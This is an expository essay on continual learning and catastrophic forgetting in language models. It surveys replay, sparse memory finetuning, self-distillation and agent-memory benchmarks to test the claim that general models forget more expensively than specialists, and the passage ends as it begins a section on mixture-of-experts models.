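An obvious remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which scores each weight by its importance to an old task and penalises later changes to the important ones. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters that learned a series of tasks. With a light penalty, the model learned new tasks well, but by the end of the series its score on each task had fallen by about 10 per cent on average. A heavy penalty nearly eliminated this loss, but the model then learned new tasks far less well than it did with no protection. This is the trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity,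 the ability to gain new knowledge.

Ning and colleagues attribute part of the problem to each weight serving many unrelated concepts. Keeping a weight fixed for one task also fixes it for every other task that uses it. When they protected the weights important to one task, this restricted other tasks' concepts 91 to 96 per cent as much as the protected task's own. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features that mostly stand for one concept each. When they protected features instead of weights, the figure fell to between 43 and 61 per cent.

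### The case that cost grows with generality

O'Neill and Partridge make the fullest case that breadth makes forgetting more expensive. They work for Baseten, which sells a service for running specialised models and so would profit if they were right.

*Continual Learning Explains Interesting Phenomena Human Memory* (2025), a blog post about the brain by the researcher Beren Millidge, suggests that a long-term memory is more like a set of pointers to other representations than a full record of an event. The memory of a day out with a friend, for example, points to the brain's general representation of that friend. Learning keeps changing those representations, so the pointers go out of date. The brain could refresh every memory regularly, but the work would grow with the number of memories, and it would defeat the purpose of long-term storage, which is to keep memories while mostly leaving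 them alone.

Software has a similar problem. Many search systems use a neural network to turn each document into a list of numbers. If the owner retrains the network, the old lists can no longer be compared with the new ones, so the owner has to process every document again.

O'Neill and Partridge extend the idea from the number of memories to the range of knowledge. They compare a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. The first is trained on thousands of examples of a bounded task, and its owner can retrain it whenever the documents change, so they consider that problem essentially solved. An employee does work that nobody can list in advance, and may have to follow an instruction for years after hearing it once. A very general model in that job risks breaking something unrelated every time it learns, a risk that a narrow specialist mostly avoids. They conclude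 that the overhead of generality "grows faster than linearly with scope", and expect thousands or even millions of specialists, with a router to choose between them.

They offer no measurement of that growth. One way to estimate it is to count pairs of fields. If any two fields of knowledge can interfere with each other, ten fields have 45 possible conflicts and a hundred have 4,950, so ten times the breadth means 110 times as many possible conflicts. But nobody knows what share of those pairs would actually interfere.

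Millidge's post gives this conclusion only limited support, because Millidge labels the post "mostly speculation" and the burden it describes depends on how much a system remembers, not on how many subjects the memories cover. A legal specialist with forty years of case files could have more to keep up to date than a general assistant with shallow knowledge of everything. The brain also tolerates considerable change. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes how neural representations shift continuously while behaviour stays stable.

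The problem also affects modular systems. Millidge writes that when two parts of a system exchange internal representations and both keep learning, they gradually lose the ability to communicate. A possible remedy is to keep the channel between them fixed and let each part learn to translate to and from it, as people do with words. O'Neill and Partridge's specialists would have such a channel in the programming interfaces they use to communicate. But a generalist can use the same remedy by storing its memories as text, which later versions of the model can still read.

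O'Neill and Partridge also doubt that better training methods will remove the problem. Some methods change only a few weights at a time. This works if knowledge divides cleanly, they argue, but networks generalise well because they reuse the same features for many purposes. Other methods freeze part of the network or update it slowly, and the frozen parts can no longer improve.

### Ten fields, one at a time

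To see when breadth would be expensive, suppose a developer adds ten fields of knowledge to a system, one after another, and training on the data for one field costs c.

If the developer retrains the network on everything each time, the first round costs c, the second 2c and the tenth 10c, for a total of 55c. Ten separate modules cost 10c, plus the cost of training a router. A single network that replays 5 per cent of the data from each earlier field in each round costs 10c for the new material and 0.05 × 45c for the old, or 12.25c in total. For n fields and a replay share of r, the total is nc + r × n(n − 1)/2 × c.

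The second term grows with the square of the number of fields. It disappears if the developer can limit old data to a fixed share of each training run, such as 1 per cent, however many fields the network has already been trained on.

| Approach | 10 fields | 100 fields | 1,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything each time | 55c | 5,050c | 500,500c |
| One network, replaying 5% of each earlier field | 12.25c | 347.5c | 25,975c |
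| One network, with old data as 1% of each run | 10.1c | 101c | 1,010c |
| Separate modules, before routing | 10c | 100c | 1,000c |

If each field has a billion tokens and the network is the size of Kimi K2.5, c is about $400. Training on ten fields then costs $4,000 with modules, $4,900 with 5 per cent replay and $22,000 with full retraining, so the saving from modules is trivial for a large developer. At a thousand fields, modules cost $400,000 and 5 per cent replay costs about $10 million. So O'Neill and Partridge would be right that cost grows faster than the number of fields if every old field needed its own fixed share of replay.

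A real general model also has a lot of earlier training that its first update could erase. If it was originally trained on 20 trillion tokens, replaying 5 per cent of them would take a trillion tokens and cost about $400,000, while the update's new material would cost $400 to learn. If old data only had to make up 1 per cent of the update run, the replay would take about 10 million tokens and cost $4. The case for modules depends on which of these amounts of replay is closer to what networks need.

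Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found evidence that preventing forgetting can take little extra training. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, they trained models of different sizes on new fields and mixed in varying amounts of pretraining data. Making as little as 1 per cent of the mixture pretraining data kept the model from forgetting the pretraining set.

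That is encouraging for a generalist, but the result concerns how well a model predicts pretraining text on average, and a model can keep a good average while losing a rare skill. If a subject made up a thousandth of the original data, a random sample of 10 million tokens would contain only about 10,000 tokens on it. A developer might have to identify which rare subjects were at risk and replay them deliberately.

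Ning and colleagues used the other kind of replay, which keeps a fixed amount of data for each earlier task. They stored only 200 sequences per task and trained the model to keep its features stable on them. On a series of tasks from different fields, their Gemma model retained more with this method than with any other they tried. A thousand tasks would require 200,000 stored sequences, so the amount of stored data does grow with breadth, but it starts small.

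Replay has drawbacks besides the computing it requires. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, rate it as the most direct protection against forgetting but note that it takes storage and that keeping old data raises privacy problems. They report that separate modules nearly eliminate forgetting but weaken transfer between tasks. A company that builds on another developer's published weights may not have the original training data, and would then have to replay a substitute such as public web text.

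### Changing a few memory slots

Other methods reduce forgetting without replay. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) regard replay as a poor long-term solution, because the more a model learns, the more old data it has to rehearse. They instead tried to confine each update to a small part of the network.

Their model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a store of a million memory slots replaced part of one middle layer. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of the slots. To teach the model something, the researchers recorded which slots the new text used, then ranked them with a formula from document search that normally picks out the words that distinguish one document from others. A slot ranked high if the new text used it often and ordinary text seldom did. Slots that help with grammar, for example, rank low because all text uses them.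 The researchers updated only the top-ranked slots, 500 of them in the main test, and froze everything else.

The researchers taught the model a thousand trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on general-knowledge questions from another source. After full training, its score on those questions had fallen by 89 per cent. With LoRA it fell by 71 per cent, and with sparse memory training by only 11 per cent, although the model had learned the new facts equally well. (Removing the LoRA adapter undoes that loss, but the new facts go with it.)

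When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new text used, instead of only selected ones, the model forgot more and learned no better. They also found that a typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, and that changing as few as 25 was sometimes enough for a correct answer.

The developer can make the record of ordinary use once, from a thousand batches of general text, and store it, so the computation needed for a lesson does not grow with the number of earlier lessons. But the record does not cover facts that the model learns later, so the developer might need to make a new one from time to time over a long series of updates.

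These experiments only partly answer O'Neill and Partridge, who expect sparse updates to work when knowledge divides cleanly, as trivia facts do. A model can also look facts up without any training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and name reasoning, coding and larger models as the next things to try. The method does not, however, require a new model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory slots to an already trained model with half a billion parameters, which then learned new facts with little forgetting.

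### Staying close to the original behaviour

How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates answers written by someone else, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare how well each method preserved old abilities at the same level of success on the new task.

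Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but substantially damaged the old abilities, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the difference. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. One set of training labels marked every even digit as 0, which made the network give up its other correct answers for no benefit. Reinforcement learning let it keep whichever correct answers it already tended to give.

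The researchers measured the change in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question x, this is the sum over all possible answers y of

π₀(y|x) × log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the answer and π is the probability after training. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. Averaged over the new task's questions, the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse guide. When the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

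This weakens the link between forgetting and breadth, because the divergence can be measured without knowing what else the model can do. A developer can limit forgetting by teaching each task while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. O'Neill and Partridge discuss this research in an appendix and accept that the training objective may cause forgetting, but they do not revise their claim about generality. The same divergence might still come with more forgetting in a broader model, and *RL's Razor* leaves open whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

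Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and the language models made 64 attempts at each question. Self-distillation can provide a similar benefit from written examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's example answer, while the student gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's at each token of the student's answer.

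The method works because a good model can learn from an example in its input before its weights change. On a test of tool use, the original model succeeded 42 per cent of the time without examples and 100 per cent with them. The teacher's behaviour also stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the examples directly.

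A 7-billion-parameter model then learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, whereas under supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. Self-distillation also worked for teaching the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in its original training data. The model then answered 89 per cent of direct questions entirely correctly, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required it to use the facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 per cent.

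Self-distillation took four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and about 2.5 times as much computing. At that rate, the ten fields in the earlier calculation would take 25c, about twice as much as 5 per cent replay. But the computing per field would stay the same as fields were added, so self-distillation would start to use less than 5 per cent replay at just over 60 fields.

It also worked better in larger models. On the science questions it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Small models were worse at learning from the examples in their input, so they made worse teachers. If that pattern continues, dividing a large model into small specialists would mean each one took less compute to train per token but was harder to teach without damaging its existing abilities.

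Three skills are too few to show how a model would fare after hundreds of updates. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that some loss of earlier abilities remains. If each update removed half a per cent of what remained of an old ability, a hundred updates would remove about 39 per cent. The researchers also had difficulty using the method for larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it had not done so before.

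Later work supports the general approach and tries to improve the balance between learning and forgetting. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a self-distilling model keeps its ability to solve earlier tasks, while supervised fine-tuning overwrites knowledge that conflicts with the new training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that achieved a better balance than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm when learning a set of programming tasks. *iSDFT* (2026) offers a version in which the student need not match the teacher fully, so a developer can give up some plasticity for more stability.

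### Learning at several speeds

These methods change how a developer trains an ordinary network, whereas Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) change the network itself in *Nested Learning*. They point out that a standard language model has only two speeds of memory, since its attention responds to every new token and its weights never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks that update at intermediate rates. Fast blocks pick up new information quickly but soon lose it, while slow blocks keep more lasting knowledge. Because the blocks pass knowledge around in a loop, the network can partly recover what a fast block has forgotten.

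In tests that required learning more and more categories of text, such as types of banking enquiry, a model with Hope's memory system was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods compared. Behrouz and colleagues also describe how to build the new blocks from the weights of an already trained model. They do not regard forgetting as solved, because a network of limited capacity has to lose something as it learns more. O'Neill and Partridge accept that the approach may work, but object that someone must choose how many speeds to use and how fast each should be, with little to guide the choice.

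A network that remembers everything can still fail as a continual learner, because earlier training can leave it in a state from which it learns later tasks badly. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and others drew wide attention to the problem with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes it as serious but not universal. Common techniques, such as shrinking the weights slightly during training, can reduce it substantially, and some researchers think it results partly from the abrupt switches between tasks in experiments.

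Any model that keeps learning for years may lose plasticity, including a specialist. A generalist might lose it sooner, however, because it would be learning from every field.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes that the right algorithm can eliminate forgetting. He and his former student Khurram Javed described the approach of their new company, Oak Lab, in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the network would also learn. Most weights would barely change in response to a new example, so most existing knowledge would be preserved.

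The second part of the approach is continual backpropagation, the algorithm from the *Nature* paper. An ordinary network starts with varied random weights and gradually loses that variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then determines which are useful.

Javed said that a developer could not apply these algorithms to an existing language model, because the network must learn how to learn from the beginning. Retraining a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost roughly $8 million in computing by the earlier estimate, so a large company could afford to try. The two founders still have to combine the parts into a working system, which Sutton hopes to do within a couple of years. Their target is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, which Javed called impossible with current technology.

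A cure for forgetting would remove O'Neill and Partridge's main reason for expecting specialists, but Sutton and Javed still do not expect a single set of weights to do everything. Sutton predicted many minds that share a single design. Javed explained that the world contains more than any one system can learn, so different copies would learn different things from their own experience. He also wants to teach his own version of a model without competing with 100,000 other users over what it learns. Both expect many networks, as the cost argument predicts, but each network would be a general learner with goals rather than a bounded service.

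### Breadth and size

None of these experiments measures how forgetting changes with a model's breadth while its size stays fixed. Most compare training methods on the same model. Others compare models of different sizes, with conflicting results. In *RL's Razor*, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities but lost them in much the same way. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites several studies in which larger models forget less and pretraining helps more as models grow.

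The essay also argues from everyday practice. Developers train language models in several stages, on very different kinds of data, from web pages to worked examples to reinforcement learning. If each stage wiped out the one before, the procedure would fail. Large, broad networks can therefore absorb at least a few major changes in training, although developers choose the data for each stage carefully and often smooth the transition between them.

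It is unclear whether breadth makes forgetting worse or better. A model that covers more fields has to store more in the same number of weights, so new learning should interfere with old learning more often. But earlier learning can also make new material easier to learn. The same essay mentions a 1993 finding that training a network on related tasks first reduced the interference between later ones. A model that already knows chemistry and biology might learn pharmacology with smaller changes to its weights than a narrow model would need, and so lose less of what it already knew.

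A direct test would train several networks of the same size on one, ten and a hundred fields. Every network would get the same amount of practice in one shared field, because a barely learned skill might be easier to lose. Researchers would then teach all of them the same new subject, to the same standard, and measure both the damage to the shared field and the amount of replay needed to prevent it. If the replay needed grew in proportion to the number of fields, the total training required would follow the quadratic row of the table, and specialists would have a real advantage at a few hundred fields. If replay stayed near 1 per cent of each training run, forgetting would add almost nothing to the training a broad network needs.

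## Learning without changing weights, and what benchmarks show

The cost argument tends to leave out agents that keep their weights frozen and learn from records outside the network. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers both this kind of learning and weight updates in one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that uses e to update θ or s. Cursor's live training changes θ, a coding assistant's notes change s, and some systems change both. Most older research on continual learning dealt only with θ. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats that work as one part of a much wider range of methods.

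### What a frozen model can keep

The simplest record outside the weights is the context, the text the model reads before it replies. An agent can keep its whole history there, including its mistakes and the corrections it received. When the history grows too long, the agent can summarise it in notes, save procedures that work as skills, or store records in a database and search it when a similar job comes up. All of these rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to use facts and examples in its input without further training.

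Notes move the cost of learning from training to use, because the model has to read them again for each job. On a model the size of Kimi K2.5, reading 10,000 tokens of notes takes about 1.6 seconds of GPU time, or 0.13 cents at the rent assumed earlier. Reading them 300 times would cost about 40 cents, as much as training a private version on a million tokens. The notes take up about 40 kilobytes, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for an adapter. Because all users share the same weights, the provider can batch their requests.

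An agent cannot keep adding notes to its context indefinitely. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of notes each working day, it would have half a million after 250 days and would have to compress or search them. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) point out that long contexts take a lot of computation and make models less accurate, that compression can discard something important, and that a frozen model cannot adapt to a fundamental change in its work. They propose that agents learn quickly through an external memory and only occasionally train the core model on what has accumulated there.

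### Separating learning from ability

An agent can score well without learning on the job if its model could already do the work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences of problems with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only through experience. The six sequences cover software repair, radio monitoring, epidemiology, database queries, poker and sales forecasting, and contain 301 problems in all.

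In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

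Each system goes through the problems twice, once keeping its history and once starting afresh every time. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(after a reset),

where r is the reward. To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained, which is the maximum reward minus its average reward after a reset.

Suppose an agent uses 9 of its 15 queries per question after a reset and 6 when it keeps its history. Its reward is 0.4 after a reset and 0.6 with its history, so the gain is 0.2. If the maximum reward is 1, the normalised gain is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or 33 per cent. A stronger model that needs 3 queries in both cases earns a higher reward, 0.8, but its gain is zero.

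| What the agent keeps | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code's own summarised history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Memories that the program Mem0 extracts and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
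| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| A playbook that the program ACE maintains | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clear for ACE, which cost over three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 tied with plain context in the paper and is slightly ahead on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, by 22.4 to 18.9 per cent, a difference smaller than the margins of error. Keeping everything in context is also easier over these sequences of 12 to 120 problems than it would be over years of work.

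Agents with frozen weights can still lose what they learn during use. Asawa and colleagues measured how well agents kept earlier lessons by their gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, and how well they learned new ones by their gain on later problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at keeping lessons. GPT-5.4 kept almost none, whether it used ACE or its full history. Agents also persisted in early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. In the epidemiology sequence, no system learned much, although experts had judged the pattern learnable.

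None of the systems updated its weights, so the benchmark cannot show whether training would have worked better. (Tencent has a benchmark with almost the same name. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, it supplies new knowledge in the prompt and tests whether a model can reason with it, not whether an agent improves from job to job.)

### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 of them, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent first works out which later bug fixes matter to the team, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, checks the core's security, and finally writes a list of known faults for customers who already bought the chip.

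A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. An agent that fails an assignment cannot attempt the remaining levels of that ladder, which also count as failed. The benchmark covered 17 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent and manages its memory. The weights stayed frozen, but agents could carry notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

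The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 per cent of levels with one try at each. In a second run, an agent that failed a level was told which checklist category it had fallen short on and could resubmit once. The same combination then passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders, or 23.3 per cent. That run cost $721, compared with $411 for the first. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, some of which may have come simply from having a second try.

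These scores do not measure how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75 per cent chance of passing any level it reached would finish 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of the ladders and pass 46 per cent of the levels, almost exactly what Claude Code did. Claude Code may still have learned a lot and needed to, because later levels have longer checklists. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the same agent and erase its memory between ladders, which *Continual Learning Exam* leaves for later work. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that, on agent benchmarks in general, nobody can credit an improvement to memory without a matched run that starts afresh.

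The harness made a large difference. With feedback, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of this gap, but so may better planning or tool use.

Neither benchmark has results for the newest models. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench stops at Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while its leaderboards for other tests include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Current agents may well learn more from their notes than the ones tested.

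### Which lessons carry over

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, did compare agents with and without a reset. They gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or traffic, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh.

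The agents that kept their history found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final solutions were 7.6 points better with its history, but the other four agents' results changed by less than a point. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution earlier. After Qin and colleagues allowed for the timing and quality of that first solution, keeping the history gave no agent an advantage.

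In another test, agents received only written summaries of earlier experiments. Overall, summaries from related problems produced final results no better than summaries from unrelated ones. Some did harm, as when very specific advice led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model. The series contained only three to five problems, so the agents had little time to build expertise. But saving time is worth money even when the final result is the same, and here the saving required no training.

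*Learning on the Job*, which also kept the weights frozen, shows larger gains on a narrower kind of learning. Agents attempted each of 97 customer-service cases for a bank four times, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent wrote down a rule for next time. Without this memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in 10.3 per cent when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and in 17 per cent when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same kind of corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

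The agents improved when a case was repeated, but lessons from one case helped little with others. When an agent first tried the later cases, its memory already held rules from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Improving on repeated cases is still useful to a bank, where the same problems recur constantly. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The agents also received perfectly reliable feedback, which made their job easier than it would be in a real bank.

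Each model could also use the rules the other had written. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts with Claude's rules, more than with its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4 per cent with Mistral's. This affects the cost of updates because a written memory, unlike an adapter, can still be used after the model that produced it is replaced.

Learning across many kinds of task can cause problems even when an agent stores what it learns in notes rather than in its weights. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, found that an instruction learned from one family of code repairs could make an agent worse at another. When the agent retrieved only notes from the matching family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816, although the notes were the same. In 27 further comparisons, the divided memory beat a shared one by 0.063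 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, which means the shared memory did slightly worse than the agent that never updated.

O'Neill and Partridge expect general systems to suffer from this kind of interference. But Cheng and colleagues fixed it by sorting the notes into separate groups, which takes far fewer resources than maintaining separate models. A single frozen model could then use all of the notes.

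### Where training did better

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compared updating a model's notes with updating its weights. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions or notes, and four trained all its weights by imitation, distillation or reinforcement learning. One of the remaining two compressed text into a small trained component, and the other compressed it into temporary weight changes, a form of test-time training. The results depended on what had changed in the model's environment.

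| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | Self-distillation built up skills | Rewritten instructions lost earlier gains |
| Particular facts | Reinforcement learning updated some facts safely | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
| A weak pattern, over several years | Self-distillation and one compression method | Rewritten instructions and reinforcement learning did worse on later years |
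| The agent's surroundings, through its own actions | A playbook and imitation training both helped | Success fell steeply in long chains of actions |

In the test with new kinds of task, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then to answer biology questions. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the best version, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

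Forgetting is easier to prevent with GEPA than with weight updates. The test carried a single set of instructions from stage to stage, but a developer could save the finance version and load it for finance questions, much as Cheng and colleagues sorted their notes.

The test with changed facts used batches of 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, because training pulled the model back towards its earlier answers and corrupted some of them. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, improved by an average of 1.6 points out of 100 on the changed facts without that kind of damage. None of the eight methods let the model look up the current article, as a deployed agent with a search tool would.

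The best case for changing weights came from company reports. The model read annual filings from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. Before training it was right about half the time. With self-distillation, its accuracy on years it had not yet trained on climbed to about 62 per cent, while GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis and did worse. A faint pattern spread over thousands of documents may be hard to put into a written rule, and training does not need one. (Qwen3-8B dates from 2025, so it may already have read about how those companies fared.)

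The last test used chains of actions in a webmail program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model went from zero to 40 per cent after training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, but completed only 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. These results do not show which method is better, because the models and the sources of the lessons differed.

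*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. That conclusion is fair for an 8-billion-parameter model that does not reason before it answers. But larger models learn better from examples in their input, as the self-distillation experiments showed. They should also make better use of notes, so prompts alone may be enough in more of these situations for a frontier model.

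### What older benchmarks measured

Before agents had memories of this kind, researchers mostly tested continual learning by training a model on one dataset after another. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used eight datasets, including science questions, Chinese social-media posts, German news, Python code and arithmetic. They reported the average final score and the backward transfer, which is roughly how much the score on each dataset had changed since the model finished training on it. They also tested whether the model still had abilities that none of the eight datasets taught.

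Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model solved 28.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before the training and 2 per cent after it. Some of the drop may have come from the model learning to stop showing its working, rather than losing knowledge, because the arithmetic datasets gave only final answers. Wang and colleagues found that examples with written reasoning helped to preserve old abilities.

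On the eight datasets themselves, the same model averaged 41.9 with six examples in its prompt, 49.9 after training on the datasets in turn, and 56.6 when it also replayed 10 per cent of the old data. Training gave higher scores, but the frozen model saw only six examples and kept no record of its experience, so it was not a learning agent in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues also did not compare a single model with eight specialists of the same total cost. The benchmark remains a reasonable test of how much forgetting a training method causes, and researchers still use it. *SAE-FD* (2026), for example, used it to test a method for protecting a model's internal features.

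In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can keep updating an old model instead of replacing it. They divided web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly batches and trained one model with 3 billion parameters on each batch in order. For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch about every two years on all the pages available by then.

With replay and a suitable schedule of learning rates, the updated model predicted text almost as well as the series of new models and needed 2.6 times less computing. Without replay, it forgot the older pages badly. In one of the main replay settings, half of each month's training went to old data, far more than the 1 per cent that was enough in Bethune and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. But the share stayed at half however many months had passed, so the computing needed for each update did not grow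 as history accumulated, which favours a generalist. When Li and colleagues instead gave every past month as much training as the current one, the model learned new material poorly.

Web pages from different months are more alike than law and medicine are, so this is only indirect evidence about breadth. Replay hurt performance on fast-changing subjects, such as the documentation for the programming library PyTorch, where old pages are often wrong. *TiC-LM* shows that updating a model can take much less compute than retraining it, but both options change a general model's weights. The paper doesn't test either a frozen model with a search tool or a set of specialist models.

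### Do the weights have to change?

The benchmarks do not establish that advanced AI must keep changing its weights on the job. Agents with frozen weights already learn the layout of a database, the right answer to a recurring complaint, and how to start faster on a familiar kind of problem. But even the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only a quarter of the gain available to it. Poor use of notes is not evidence that training would do better, though, and no benchmark here has compared note-taking with training on frontier models.

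Weight updates look most useful for new skills and for patterns that are hard to write down. Much of that learning would help many users, so a developer could include it in occasional shared updates. Private facts and procedures could stay in notes. A system like the one Dorovatas and colleagues propose would then rarely need private changes to a full set of weights, the only kind of update that looked unaffordable earlier. That weakens the cost argument even if frozen weights are not enough on their own.

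Nobody has yet tested the argument directly by comparing one general learner with several specialists at equal total cost. Researchers could give four teams the same budget, say $10,000 each, to complete a thousand jobs in ten fields. The first team would use a general model with a single memory, the second the same model with a folder of notes for each field, the third a general model that also updates its weights, and the fourth ten separately trained specialists and a router. The budget would have to cover training, running, storage and testing. Some jobs would need knowledge from two fields, and the rules in some fields would change halfway through.

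The researchers would also need to test a copy of each system that started afresh on every job, to separate learning from initial ability. They should repeat the comparison with larger budgets and more fields, because if the cost argument is right, the specialists' advantage will grow with both breadth and the number of updates. If the specialists beat the model with a single memory but not the one with ten folders, the saving would come from organising what the system has learned, and a developer could get it without building separate models.

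## Sparse experts inside a single model

A mixture of experts divides a model's weights within a single network, whereas sorting an agent's notes into folders leaves the model undivided. If each subject had its own experts, updating the model on one subject would not affect the others, and a general model would have the main advantage claimed for separate specialists.

### One token, four experts

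A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feedforward network with several, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them for each token. All tokens usually still share the same attention weights.

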